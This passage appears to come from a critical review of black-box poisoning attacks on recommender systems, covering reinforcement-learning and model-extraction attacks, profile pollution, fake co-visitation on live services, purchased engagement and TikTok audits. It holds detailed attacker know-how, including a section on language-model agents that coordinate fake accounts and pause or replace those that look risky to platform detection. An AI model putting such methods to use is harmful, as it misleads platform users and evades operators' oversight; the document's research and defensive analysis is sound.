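In the transfer simulations, the attacker submits the fake accounts without seeing how the target reacts. On most platforms an attacker could do better, because anyone with an account can see the recommendations it receives. The attacker can use these lists in place of gradients in two main ways. With reinforcement learning, the attacker tries out fake interactions, watches whether the promoted item appears on more lists, and favors the interactions that worked. With model extraction, the attacker trains a copy of the target on the target's lists and computes gradients on the copy.

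### How much an output reveals

Exact scores would reveal the most about the model. Suppose a matrix factorisation model uses vectors of length 16, and the attacker has 16 accounts with sufficiently different histories. If the attacker can see every item's score for each account, those scores determine all the item vectors, up to a change of coordinates. The attacker then knows how the model relates any two items without seeing any of its parameters.

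Platforms usually show a list without scores. An ordered list of ten films from the 1,682 in MovieLens 100K carries at most about 107 bits of information, including 22 from the order. Real lists carry less because the same popular films keep appearing. Model extraction uses the whole list, while reinforcement learning typically uses only the part about the promoted item. An attacker who records only whether that item appears gets at most one bit per list.

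How the attacker can observe outputs also depends on whether the lists are personal. To see personal lists, the attacker needs accounts with suitable histories. A list such as "customers who viewed this item also viewed" is on a public page, so the attacker can read it without influencing the recommender.

### Rewards from the attacker's own accounts

PoisonRec (Song and colleagues, 2020) uses reinforcement learning to build fake histories. The state is the history so far, each action adds an item to it, and the reward depends on how often the platform recommends the promoted items. The program picks each item by going down a binary tree, so a choice among 1,682 films becomes at most 11 choices between two branches. In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) object that an attacker rarely knows how often the platform recommends an item. A seller might see view counts for their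 own products, but an ordinary user would not.

Nguyen and colleagues reran PoisonRec alongside the gradient attack by Li and colleagues, with equal budgets, on ten combinations of dataset and recommender. PoisonRec had the higher hit ratio in four and the gradient attack in six, and their hit ratios never differed by more than 0.0019. For matrix factorisation trained on pairs of MovieLens 100K films, PoisonRec raised HR@10 from 0.0018 to 0.0134, and the gradient attack raised it to 0.0115. This does not mean that access to outputs is as useful as white-box access, because Li and colleagues designed their attack for factorisation models trained on ratings, so its gradients did not match the recommenders in this test.

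*Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduces CopyAttack, which uses reinforcement learning to choose real people's histories to copy from one film site to another. Copying works because many platforms share items, and it saves the attacker from inventing plausible histories. The state is the set of profiles already copied. Each action picks another profile that contains the promoted film and sets how much of it to keep, from 10% to 100%, centred on that film. The attacker also controls 50 accounts for observing recommendations, and the reward is the share of them that are recommended the film.

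Suppose the program is equally likely to pick profile A or profile B. After it picks A, the film appears on 10 of the 50 lists, for a reward of 0.2. After it picks B, the film appears on 4, for a reward of 0.08. The program adjusts its own parameters in proportion to the reward multiplied by the slope of log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Over many trials, it learns to choose A more often. The attacker can calculate this slope from its own program, so it does not need one from the recommender.

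Fan and colleagues copied profiles from Flixster to a MovieLens dataset with 19,267 users, and from Netflix to another with 38,087. The program chooses among 93,702 Flixster profiles by working down a tree with three levels and at most 46 branches at each point. The attacker could copy up to 30 profiles and checked the 50 accounts after every three copies, so one full pass took ten rounds of queries and returned 500 recommendation lists.

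| Attack | HR@20, Flixster to MovieLens | HR@20, Netflix to MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0378 | 0.0461 |
| Random profiles | 0.0391 | 0.0468 |
| Best simple rule: random profiles containing the promoted film, shortened | 0.1772 | 0.1016 |
| CopyAttack | 0.2596 | 0.2704 |

These hit ratios are much less impressive than they look. To save time, Fan and colleagues ranked each test item against 100 randomly sampled items instead of the whole catalogue. If they did the same for the promoted films, a film placed at random would be in the top 20 about 20% of the time. A hit would then mean only that the film was in roughly the top fifth of the catalogue, the first 1,400 of 6,984 films. The promoted films each had fewer than ten interactions, so the attack made very obscure films slightly more visible than average but did not put them in front of a quarter of users.

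The number of accounts also understates the size of the attack. Thirty accounts are an attack size of 0.16% on the smaller MovieLens dataset, but the copied profiles averaged 695 films, since people who have watched obscure films tend to have watched many others. Together the profiles add about 20,850 interactions, or nearly 5% of the data.

Fan and colleagues did not compare CopyAttack with a white-box attack, so their results don't give the cost of lacking gradients.

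### Copying a sequential recommender

*Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) uses the target's whole list of recommendations. "Data-free" means that the attacker has no real users' histories and has to make some up. The attacker starts a history with a random item, queries the target for the next item, adds one of the recommended items to the history and repeats. This produces artificial histories, each with the target's recommendations.

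The attacker then trains a surrogate model to produce the same lists. The training loss penalises the surrogate if it does not score each item above the next one on the list by a set margin. It also penalises the surrogate if listed items do not score sufficiently above random unlisted ones. The attacker can compute gradients on the finished surrogate as often as they like. Confusingly, papers on this method call the surrogate the "white-box" model because the attacker can see inside it.

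*A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loss that turns positions into weights. The item in position j gets the value α^(j−1), and a further formula converts these values into weights that add up to 1. With the paper's preferred α of 0.97, first place counts about 1.6 times as much as tenth. The paper justifies the weights by the finding that people pay most attention to the top of a list. But the attacker still can't see the target's real scores, so the weights are an assumption about how those scores fall with position.

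Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on three recommenders. NARM is a recurrent neural network, while SASRec and BERT4Rec are transformers, the type of network used in language models. The table gives the average share of the target's top ten items that also appear in the copy's top ten. The first figure in each cell is for the 2021 method, which they reran, and the second is for their own.

| Target | MovieLens 1M | Steam (games) | Amazon Beauty |
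|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 0.747 / 0.757 | 0.722 / 0.763 | 0.381 / 0.468 |
| SASRec | 0.662 / 0.724 | 0.702 / 0.782 | 0.423 / 0.433 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.581 / 0.631 | 0.607 / 0.721 | 0.342 / 0.362 |

The copies match the originals much less closely on Beauty, which has 54,542 products and an average history of nine interactions. A copy can also recommend about as well as the original without recommending the same items. For SASRec on Beauty, the copy found users' actual next purchases almost as often as the original (0.489 against 0.493), although fewer than half of the two models' top ten items matched.

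The number of queries depends on the number and length of the artificial histories. Building one history of 200 items takes about 200 lists, so building 1,000 such histories would take about 200,000. A sequential recommender can respond immediately to each click, so a single account could supply many of these lists, but a person or program would still have to make every click.

Both papers then use the copy for profile pollution. The attacker takes a real user's history and adds the promoted item as a placeholder. The attacker then uses the gradient to find how the placeholder's vector should change to raise the promoted item's score, and replaces the placeholder with a real item whose vector lies in that direction. In the 2026 experiments, the attacker altered the histories of about 1% of the users in each dataset, adding ten items to each of 60 MovieLens histories and two items to each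 of 3,345 Steam and 402 Beauty histories.

Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 0.93 to 0.98 against the black-box targets. On MovieLens, a 95% success rate across the 60 altered histories would mean success with 57 people. The experiments assume access to those histories and don't include a comparison with an attacker who has the target's real gradients. Each copy also appears to have the same architecture as its target, which a black-box attacker would have to guess.

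The 2026 method also tries to make the added items look natural, by favouring those that real users often combine with the promoted item. The evidence that this makes pollution harder to notice is thin. In the one case the paper shows in detail, the older method adds the film *Montana* to a user's history three times. The new method adds *Montana* and two other films twice each, although few people rate a film twice.

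### Copying from public pages

*Reverse Attack*, the attack on social websites by Tzeng and co-authors mentioned earlier, applies extraction to recommenders that do not depend on the order of interactions. The attacker starts without the algorithm or the data. On sites where each item page lists similar items, the attacker goes from page to page and records the lists. On sites with only personal recommendations, the attacker creates accounts, rates random items and records the recommendations each account receives.

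The surrogate gives every item a vector of 128 numbers. Training moves two items closer together if one appears on the other's list, especially near the top. If an account disliked an item, training moves that item away from what the site recommended to the account. The attacker then works out how the vectors would have to move to bring the promoted items close to many others, and uses this to calculate which pairs of items the fake accounts should combine. On a site without ratings, each fake account makes 50 interactions, 30 of them with popular filler items.

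Zhang and colleagues built copies of the recommenders of four live services, sending no more than four requests a minute, but did not attack the services. The copy of Airbnb's recommender matched 97% of the top ten for listings in Manhattan and 81% for the whole United States, where they had collected a much smaller share of the listings. With 50,000 items from across Amazon, only about 0.014% of its catalogue, the copy matched 74% of the top ten and 50% of the top 20. The researchers took the test items from the data they had collected, so the copy had probably seen many of the same lists in training. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the rest of Amazon's catalogue.

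The tests were offline and used 100,000 lists of 20 items for each dataset and algorithm. The copies matched at least 70% of the target's top ten in every case, and 92% on average for MovieLens 100K. The table compares the resulting attack with a bandwagon attack and with the better of the two gradient attacks by Li and colleagues, which had access to the algorithm and all the data. "Alternating", "SVD" and "pairs" are three ways to train matrix factorisation. The figures are percentages of places on users' top-ten lists, not of users, so 25% means promoted items take up two and a half places on an average list.

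| Data and target | Bandwagon, 1% | From copy, 1% | Gradient, 1% | Bandwagon, 5% | From copy, 5% | Gradient, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, alternating | 1.5 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 12.4 | 25.4 | 31.2 |
| MovieLens 100K, SVD | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 25.8 | 27.6 |
| MovieLens 100K, pairs | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 13.8 | 29.8 | 36.5 |
| Amazon music, alternating | 1.3 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 20.0 | 35.9 | 47.8 |
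| Amazon music, SVD | 1.1 | 5.2 | 10.1 | 19.9 | 43.3 | 49.6 |
| Amazon music, pairs | 1.3 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 20.3 | 44.6 | 47.3 |

This comparison most directly measures what an attacker loses by having only outputs. The attack from the copy achieves 46% to 85% of the gradient attack's result at an attack size of 1%, and 75% to 94% at 5%. Knowing the algorithm and the data therefore helps most when the attacker has few accounts. According to the paper's introduction, its attack outperforms white-box attacks, but it consistently outperforms only the simple ones, which the paper also counts as white-box because they use some information about items.

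An attacker with a narrower aim needs fewer accounts. Zhang and colleagues promoted items only within the "Blues" category of the Amazon music data, which has 3,205 items and 6,772 users. With 100 fake accounts, equal to 1.5% of the category's users, the promoted items took up 43% of the places on the recommendation lists.

### Explanations as an extra output

Some recommenders also explain their suggestions. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest set of past interactions without which the item would not have been recommended. For example, a film site might show you that it would not have recommended a film if you had not watched two particular thrillers. To learn this from recommendation lists alone, an attacker would have to create accounts with and without various films in their viewing histories and compare the lists.

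*The Dark Side of Explanations* (Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, 2023) uses such explanations in an attack called H-CARS. Its surrogate model represents recommendations as logical rules that say liking certain items implies liking another. Each explanation provides a counterexample, since the rule should fail once the items named in the explanation are removed. The attacker then finds the change in the promoted item's vector that would make the rule recommend that item to real users, and chooses fake accounts that push training in that direction.

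The attacker sees either 80% or 30% of the training data and can request an explanation for any user and item. The table shows the percentage of users whose top ten included at least one of five promoted items, at an attack size of 5%. The target is NCF, and the attack on neural recommenders is by Huang and colleagues.

| Attack | MovieLens, 80% of data | MovieLens, 30% | Yelp, 80% | Yelp, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
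| Bandwagon | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Attack on neural recommenders | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Best earlier attack for incomplete data | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| H-CARS | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.16 |

On MovieLens, H-CARS beats the next-best attack by less than one user out of 943. On Yelp, which has 31,668 users, it leads by about six users when the attacker has 80% of the data and 13 when the attacker has 30%. Explanations may therefore help more when the attacker has less data. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explanations, because Chen and colleagues also used them to give the competing attacks extra training examples. In a separate test on MovieLens, explanations made the surrogate match the target more closely.

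The amount of data mattered far more than the choice of attack. Going from 30% to 80% of the data multiplied the H-CARS result by 2.6 on MovieLens and by almost five on Yelp. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, by contrast, their attack kept 91% of its gain with 30% of the ratings, though in the rerun by Chen and colleagues it fell from 0.82% to 0.23%. One likely reason is that the same percentage gave the attacker much less data in the rerun. Huang and colleagues' attacker still had 300,000 ratings, whereas Chen and colleagues used MovieLens 100K and kept only its five-star ratings.

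### Agents that adjust the attack as it runs

In the 2026 group attack, one language model acts as coordinator and gives each fake account a role for the next round. Some accounts explore, some behave like ordinary users, some promote the item and some do nothing. The coordinator receives scores for how risky each account looks and how the promoted item's rank is changing. If progress stalls or the platform seems to be ignoring interactions, the coordinator can slow down, pause or replace accounts.

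In the first few rounds, the coordinator also tries to identify the type of recommender. If interacting with the promoted item directly improves its rank, the coordinator assumes that the target compares user and item vectors. Otherwise, it assumes that the target is graph-based, so it has the accounts interact with "bridge" items that connect the promoted item to receptive users. An attacker who starts without knowing the algorithm can thus infer some of what a grey-box attacker knows.

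Nguyen and colleagues report an HR@10 of 0.0400 for unpopular films on MovieLens 100K with matrix factorisation, almost three times the best competing result of 0.0136. The competitors included two other attacks run by language-model agents. A second test gave all three agent attacks the same language model:

| Language model | Group attack | Better of the two competing agent attacks |
|---|---|---|
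| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0415 | 0.0352 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0406 | 0.0345 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0395 | 0.0334 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0370 | 0.0312 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.0316 | 0.0270 |
| Gemma 2 2B (2 billion) | 0.0224 | 0.0186 |

Here the group attack leads by only about 17% to 20%. Even with the smallest model, the competing attacks do better than they did on any comparable recommender in the main test. Much of the threefold advantage may therefore come from how the researchers set up the competing attacks.

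The choice of language model matters more than the group design in this test. The hit ratio nearly doubles from the smallest model to the strongest. Removing the coordinator, the memory or the feedback scores weakens the attack most with the smallest model, which suggests that a strong model can partly make up for their absence. But these tests don't include a coordinator that follows fixed rules, so they can't show how much the attack needs a language model.

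The attack needs little computation, though the attacker still bears the cost of the accounts. It took about 24 minutes and tens of thousands of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) to get the promoted item into a top ten for the first time. One of the competing agent attacks used millions of tokens, and the attacks that train their own models took hours.

### What the simulations allow the attacker

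All of these studies describe their attacks as black-box, but each gives the attacker something that an outsider might not get.

| Attack | What the simulation allows | What an outsider could expect |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonRec, 2020 | How often the platform recommends the promoted items | Lists for their own accounts, and perhaps a seller's view counts |
| Fan and colleagues, 2020 | A recommender that reacts to new profiles without retraining, and complete histories from another platform | A delay before most effects appear, and whatever histories are public |
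| Zhang and colleagues, 2021 | 100,000 lists, with the accounts used to collect them left out of the attack size | Public lists at a modest rate, or personal lists from accounts they have to create |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | Explanations for any user, and 30% or 80% of the training data | Explanations of their own recommendations, if any |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Lists for any invented history, and logs showing which items real users combine | Lists for histories that their accounts have actually built up |
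| Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 | The full interaction matrix, and the promoted item's average rank | Whether the item is on a list, and its place if it is |

Retraining makes the largest difference to CopyAttack. It targets PinSage, a graph neural network that computes an item's vector from the users and items connected to it, so new profiles can change the lists while all the parameters stay fixed. In terms of the bilevel problem, the simulation includes the direct effect of the fake data but no training effect. Against matrix factorisation, the lists shown to the same 50 accounts would not change until the next retraining. With weekly retraining, one pass with ten rounds of feedback would take ten weeks.

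The program would probably need more than one pass, because the tree for Flixster contains 2,163 small neural networks and each attempt trains only those along the path it took. In a simulation, the researcher can delete the copied profiles and start again, which an outsider can't do reliably. An attacker without feedback could still copy shortened profiles that contain the promoted film. This method achieved 63% of CopyAttack's gain with Flixster profiles and 25% with Netflix profiles.

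The group attack has a related problem. Its published resource use per round includes language-model calls and computing new lists, but no retraining, even though some of its targets use matrix factorisation. The attacker would also find it hard to observe an item's average rank when the item is too low to appear on any list, as unpopular items normally are at the start. Losing the interaction matrix, which the coordinator uses to find bridge items, would weaken the attack most on graph-based targets, because leaving out those items hurt it much more there than on NeuMF.

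Extraction depends less on these assumptions, because the attacker does all the trial and error on the copy. Reading public pages does not require a reset, and the copy only has to stay roughly up to date until the attack. At four requests a minute, collecting 100,000 lists takes about 17 days. Personal lists are harder to get. In the notation of *Reverse Attack*, each comes from a separate fake account. Taken literally, this means the offline test on MovieLens 100K used 100,000 accounts to plan an attack with fewer than 50, on a platform with 943 real users. An attacker could use far fewer accounts by having each one rate more films and reading the new list each time, but those ratings would also enter the training data.

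The attack results in *Reverse Attack* are based on personal lists, whereas most of the copies of live services were built from public pages. None of these studies built a copy from public pages alone and then measured an attack computed on it, although this attack would be the easiest for an outsider to carry out.

For profile pollution, the hidden logs matter little. Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of their 2026 method separately on MovieLens 1M. With BERT4Rec as the target, using the logs to choose natural-looking items raised the success rate only from 0.817 to 0.819, while the better copy of the target raised it to 0.837. An attacker without the logs would lose almost none of the effect on recommendations, but would still need a way to alter real users' histories.

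## Experiments on live platforms

In experiments published in 2013 and 2017, researchers changed the recommendations of several large services without access to the models' gradients. They worked from public descriptions of the algorithms and from the recommendation lists they could see. More recent studies measure slightly different things, such as how much fake engagement a buyer can get or how fast a feed adapts to its user.

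### Writing into other people's histories

*Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) tested profile pollution by cross-site request forgery on YouTube, Amazon and Google search. Each service recorded the forged requests as views or searches by the person who had opened the attacker's web page. The attacker needed to know roughly how a user's history affects recommendations. For YouTube, the researchers learned this from a published description of the recommender, which explained that YouTube tracked which videos people watched together. They then used new accounts to find "seed" videos that would lead YouTube to recommend the promoted ones.

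At the time, YouTube showed 20 to 40 suggestions beside each video and based at most two of them on the viewer's history. The researchers chose 100 channels at random from the 2,000 with the most subscribers and promoted 25 videos from each channel to a new account. They then opened 114 other videos. For all 100 channels, promoted videos filled both personalized slots every time. This was an easy test because a new account has no genuine history to compete with the forged one.

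They also promoted a video of their own. Volunteers watched two new uploads one after the other, which gave the videos 65 and 68 views and linked them in YouTube's counts of videos watched together. Forging views of the first video in an account's history then made YouTube recommend the second to that account. New accounts without forged views did not get the recommendation, so the pollution must have caused it. The volunteers' views were in effect a tiny injection attack, and they were enough to create the link that the pollution relied on.

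The attack worked less well on real accounts. Of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, 14 saw a promoted video beside each of three videos they chose to watch. The test covered only one channel, and Xing and colleagues do not report how many volunteers would have seen its videos anyway, although those videos averaged only about 2,000 views. Accounts with longer histories tended to be harder to influence, but one with almost 3,500 past views still showed promoted videos nearly 80% of the time.

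On Amazon, the attack put about 78% of 3,200 best-selling products on the home page of a new visitor. Part of this result is less impressive because one of Amazon's lists showed the top results for the customer's latest search. A forged search for a product's name would tend to bring up that product, until the customer's next real search replaced it. The attack worked less well for randomly chosen products, most of them unpopular. The researchers attribute this to people rarely buying such products together with others, which leaves Amazon with few links through which to recommend them.

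Google search ranks results for a query rather than recommending items, but it also used people's histories. Forging a few recent searches raised 371 of 846 pages already in the first ten results and brought 358 of 1,290 lower pages into the first ten. The effect ended after ten minutes or four searches. To make the effect last, the researchers tried 25 sets of search terms for each page and kept the best. Even then, only 17% of the pages already in the first ten rose and stayed up through 20 further searches, and fewer than 1% of the lower pages reached the first ten.

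The method is hard to scale because the attacker has to bring each person to a particular page, usually while they are signed in to the service. Xing and colleagues argue that an attacker could reach many people by placing the code on a popular website. But an operator can block the forged requests for all its users by accepting only requests that carry a token issued by its own site. The researchers call their attacks fragile for this reason. They add that requiring a token would also stop the operator from recording genuine behaviour on other websites.

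### Working out hidden counts from public lists

In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) used a program to raise the co-visitation counts between the promoted item and chosen "anchor" items, so that the promoted item would appear on the anchors' public recommendation lists. They did not need anyone else's browser to do this.

The study defines three levels of knowledge. An attacker with high knowledge has all the counts, perhaps from an insider, and knows how popular an item must be before the service recommends it. An attacker with medium knowledge sees the public lists and each item's number of views, as on YouTube. An attacker with low knowledge sees only the lists. All three assume the service uses co-visitation, so even the weakest knows more about the algorithm than the black-box attackers in many simulations.

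View counts matter because the attacker has to overtake an item already on the list, and the service adjusts the number of times two items are viewed together for the popularity of both. Suppose the anchor has 1,000 views and the item in fifth place has 400. An outsider can't see how often people viewed both, but it can't be more than 400 times. This sets an upper limit on the fifth item's similarity to the anchor. The items above it must be at least as similar, so their limits apply to the fifth item too, and the attacker uses the lowest. The paper's formula uses the larger number of views, here 1,000, which is also valid but overestimates how hard the list is to enter. The attacker then adds visits gradually and stops when the promoted item appears.

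If the service hides view counts, the attacker estimates them from clues such as the number of reviews. When the promoted item appears earlier or later than predicted, the attacker corrects the estimates.

Yang and colleagues first compared the three levels of attacker knowledge in a simulation with 100,000 items and a budget of 5,000 fake co-visits. With high knowledge, the attacker placed the promoted item on every targeted list. With low knowledge, the attacker gained almost a third as much exposure. The simulated review counts followed popularity fairly closely, which helped the low-knowledge attacker.

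They spent about a week estimating the missing numbers, then three weeks attacking five live services from one computer. On each service, they tried to promote 20 randomly selected items and demote 20 others.

| Service | What outsiders could see | Fake co-visits per 12 hours | Result for promoted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Lists and numbers of views | About 2,400 | Each on the lists of more than 200 videos, on average |
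| eBay | Lists | 2,400 | Fewer lists than on YouTube, and a lower success rate |
| Amazon | Lists | 3,000 | Some lists entered, counting only products whose lists remained available |
| Yelp | Lists | 3,000 | Each on the lists of more than 20 restaurants, on average |
| LinkedIn | Lists | Not stated | Each on about 15 more lists, on average |

On YouTube, the attack succeeded with more than half of the chosen anchors. The successful anchors for each promoted video had over 600,000 past views in total, but the study did not measure how many people later saw or clicked the promoted video. The attack made about 100,000 fake co-visits in three weeks, but the paper does not specify whether this was the total for all 40 videos or the number for each. Getting a video into one recommendation list took at most about a dozen co-visits if the videos shared the total equally, or up to about 500 if each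 video had its own 100,000.

In a smaller test of personalized recommendations, the researchers created 25 YouTube accounts, had each watch up to 100 random videos, and let them like or subscribe to some. They then added fake co-visits between a promoted video and the videos the accounts had publicly liked or subscribed to. As they added more fake co-visits, YouTube recommended the promoted video to more of the 25 accounts. This is stronger evidence of influence on other people than the pollution experiments provide, because the attack did not alter the accounts' own histories.

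Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on eBay to its hidden view counts. They may be right, but eBay also gave much more weight to visits from registered users, and the researchers had collected only 7,000 items there, compared with about 100,000 on YouTube. The simulation is better evidence that knowing the view counts helps an attacker, because it varies only that knowledge.

On Amazon, the cost of interactions was a bigger obstacle than not knowing the model. Amazon showed lists based on views only for products with very few recent purchases, and based the rest on purchases. The researchers did not attack the purchase-based lists because they would have had to buy the products, an expense that knowing the model would not have removed.

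### Missing controls and unknown defences

Yang and colleagues counted a promotion as successful if the item appeared on a list that had not included it before, and a demotion as successful if the item disappeared. They do not report a comparison group of untouched items. Lists change on their own over three weeks, so some of these successes might have happened anyway. This is a minor concern for promotion on YouTube, since a random video is unlikely to appear by chance on 200 chosen lists, but a greater one for demotion, because items often drop off lists.

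The researchers also deliberately limited their attacks. Yang and colleagues kept theirs small, avoided YouTube anchor videos with over a million views, and reported the attacks to the companies. Xing and colleagues attacked only their own accounts and those of volunteers. A larger attack might have reached more people, or it might have triggered a defence that the small one did not, so these results can't reliably be scaled up to predict what a bigger budget would achieve.

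When an attempt failed, the researchers usually could not find out why. The service might have discarded the fake visits, the estimate might have been wrong, or another part of the recommender might have determined the list. On Yelp, the researchers could not move some items and suspected that businesses had paid for those positions.

Both studies show that an attacker could manipulate recommendations without gradients on services that relied heavily on counting pairs. Neither study ran a white-box attack on the same service, so they can't show how much better an attacker with the operator's data or gradients would have done.

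Both experiments are old, and their success rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve today. By 2017, Google researchers had described a neural network that produced personal recommendations on YouTube, and Yang and colleagues left open whether their attack would affect it. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube carried out in Kyrgyzstan, collected the suggestions that the site still shows beside a playing video. Those suggestions may now come from a very different model than the one used at the time of the experiments.

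### What purchased engagement buys

The best current data on cost come from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which has tested the market for fake engagement since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the centre's latest experiment, which ran from September to November 2025. The team published 126 non-political posts from 28 accounts on seven platforms and ordered engagement for them from ten providers.

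They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares for a stated price of €252, or about a quarter of a cent per interaction. The price is somewhat uncertain, because the study also gives €252 as the cost of a separate test with advertisements. Views were the cheapest purchase on X, where €10 would buy 156,000. Prices for a standard mix of likes, comments, views and followers were highest on X and lowest on Bluesky.

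On average, providers delivered about 76.5% of the order within 72 hours, down from 96% in 2024. The study plausibly treats slower delivery as a sign that platforms are resisting, but providers can also be slow for reasons unrelated to the platforms. The team checked how much of the engagement remained after four weeks, and whether the 30,011 accounts it identified behind the engagement still existed after five weeks.

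| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Purchased engagement remaining |
|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |

The study gives two different figures for TikTok. Platforms removed 50% of the fake accounts on average, compared with 13% in 2024, but often left the accounts' engagement in place. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts, yet 70% of the engagement remained.

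Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues rated platforms on how well they block and remove accounts, how much fake activity they remove, what manipulation costs, how fast purchased engagement arrives, how they respond to reports, and how open they are about enforcement. They did not test whether a post with purchased likes reached more real people than a similar post without them. A platform could display a fake like but ignore it when ranking posts, or delete the like after the recommender had already used it. The share of fake engagement that remains on a platform is therefore weak evidence of whether it influenced other people's feeds.

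The advertising test has the same limitation. The team spent €130 to run advertisements from purchased accounts and received 206,234 views and 200 likes. They then spent €121 on fake comments for those advertisements. Instagram ended up with 340% of the comments ordered, while X had about 25%, YouTube 21%, Facebook under 1% and TikTok none. The platforms showed the posts because the team had paid for advertising, so the views are not evidence that fake engagement caused a recommender to promote anything.

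### How fast a feed responds to its own user

Recent audits measure recommendations using scripted automated accounts. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied the main feed of TikTok's mobile app. An account first searched for one topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. A baseline account skipped everything.

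| Topic | Share of the 200 videos, interested account | Share of the 200 videos, baseline account |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |

The result fits earlier work, cited in *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), reporting that TikTok typically uses 30% to 50% of the feed to reinforce a user's known interests. Such shares are hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), political posts made up about 10% of a TikTok account's feed and 41% of an Instagram account's. The two accounts followed politicians from different countries and ran at different times, so the gap is weak evidence of which platform responds more strongly.

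Kaplan and colleagues copied one TikTok account's viewing history to new accounts. They recorded what the original account had watched and sent the same viewing records to TikTok from the new accounts, which had not played the videos. In a test with cooking videos, the feeds of four such accounts were statistically indistinguishable from the original's and contained far more cooking than the feeds of three accounts with no history. TikTok thus accepted records of viewing that never took place, much as YouTube had in 2013, though the researchers did this only to accounts they controlled.

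The clones made it possible to change one behaviour at a time. In one test, cooking made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it and 4.75% for accounts that marked it "Not Interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account without a history. In ten of 15 later runs across all three topics, "Not Interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did. When accounts that had been skipping a topic began to watch it again, its share rose significantly in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs.

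An attacker who relies on queries can therefore start to get informative personal recommendations on a controlled account within a few hundred videos. Avoiding bans may not be hard either, since *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) reports hardly any. However, the accounts in that study mostly watched videos, and a group of accounts that all promoted the same item would look more suspicious.

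The audits don't show that an account can change what other users see, because a feed can respond to its own user without any retraining. To measure influence on others, researchers would need one group of accounts to promote an item while a second group with related interests behaved normally. They would then have to compare the second group's feeds with those of similar accounts on days without an attack. TikTok has over a billion monthly users, so the accounts that researchers could responsibly run would probably have no measurable effect on a popular topic. They would have a better chance with a new video on an obscure topic.

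## Records of manipulation on deployed platforms

Researchers keep their attacks on live platforms small to avoid misleading real users. People who manipulate platforms for money or politics don't have this concern, and their campaigns show what attackers do when they can spend more freely. But these attackers rarely explain what they knew about the recommender, so investigators have to infer it from the signals the attackers faked. Twitter, now called X, provides another kind of evidence because it has published parts of its ranking system several times since 2023, increasing outsiders' access to the model on known dates.

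### What Twitter and X published

Twitter released much of its recommender's source code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reviewed it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* The release included code for training the models, but neither the trained models nor the data. Twitter said it left these out to protect users' safety and privacy, in an announcement quoted in the blog post *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*. It also withheld most of the code for training the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts, because it feared people would use the code to game the system.

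The most useful part for an attacker was a formula that Twitter published separately from the code. For each post and each viewer, trained models predict the probability of several actions, such as a like, a reply or a report. The recommender then calculates

score = Σ w(a) × P(a)

where P(a) is the predicted probability that this viewer takes action a, and w(a) is the weight that Twitter gives to the action. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from a research centre at New York University, quotes one reading of the formula. A like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered as much as 75. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a weight of −369 for a report.

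Reports about these releases use "weights" for two different things. Model weights are the parameters that training produces, and Twitter kept those. The weights in the formula are a short list of settings. An attacker who wants to know how fake interactions F would change a post's score needs

d(score)/dF = Σ w(a) × dP(a)/dF

The formula gives only the first factor. The second depends on how the models respond to new data, and the attacker can't calculate it without the models and the interactions they were trained on.

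Even the first factor caused confusion. Social Media Today reported a list that outside programmers had found in the code, which gave likes a boost of 30, retweets 20 and replies 1. An attacker who trusted that list would have bought likes, but judging by the formula, replies mattered far more. The two sets of numbers are very unlikely to describe the same step of the ranking.

The recommender that X published in 2026 relies on Phoenix, a transformer that predicts a viewer's actions from their past behaviour. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X first released the code on 20 January. X (2026) describes a ranking pipeline that anyone can run and a small pre-trained version of Phoenix in its notes on a 15 May release. Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in July to publish the entire codebase after a security review and to let outsiders check that it matched the running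 system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

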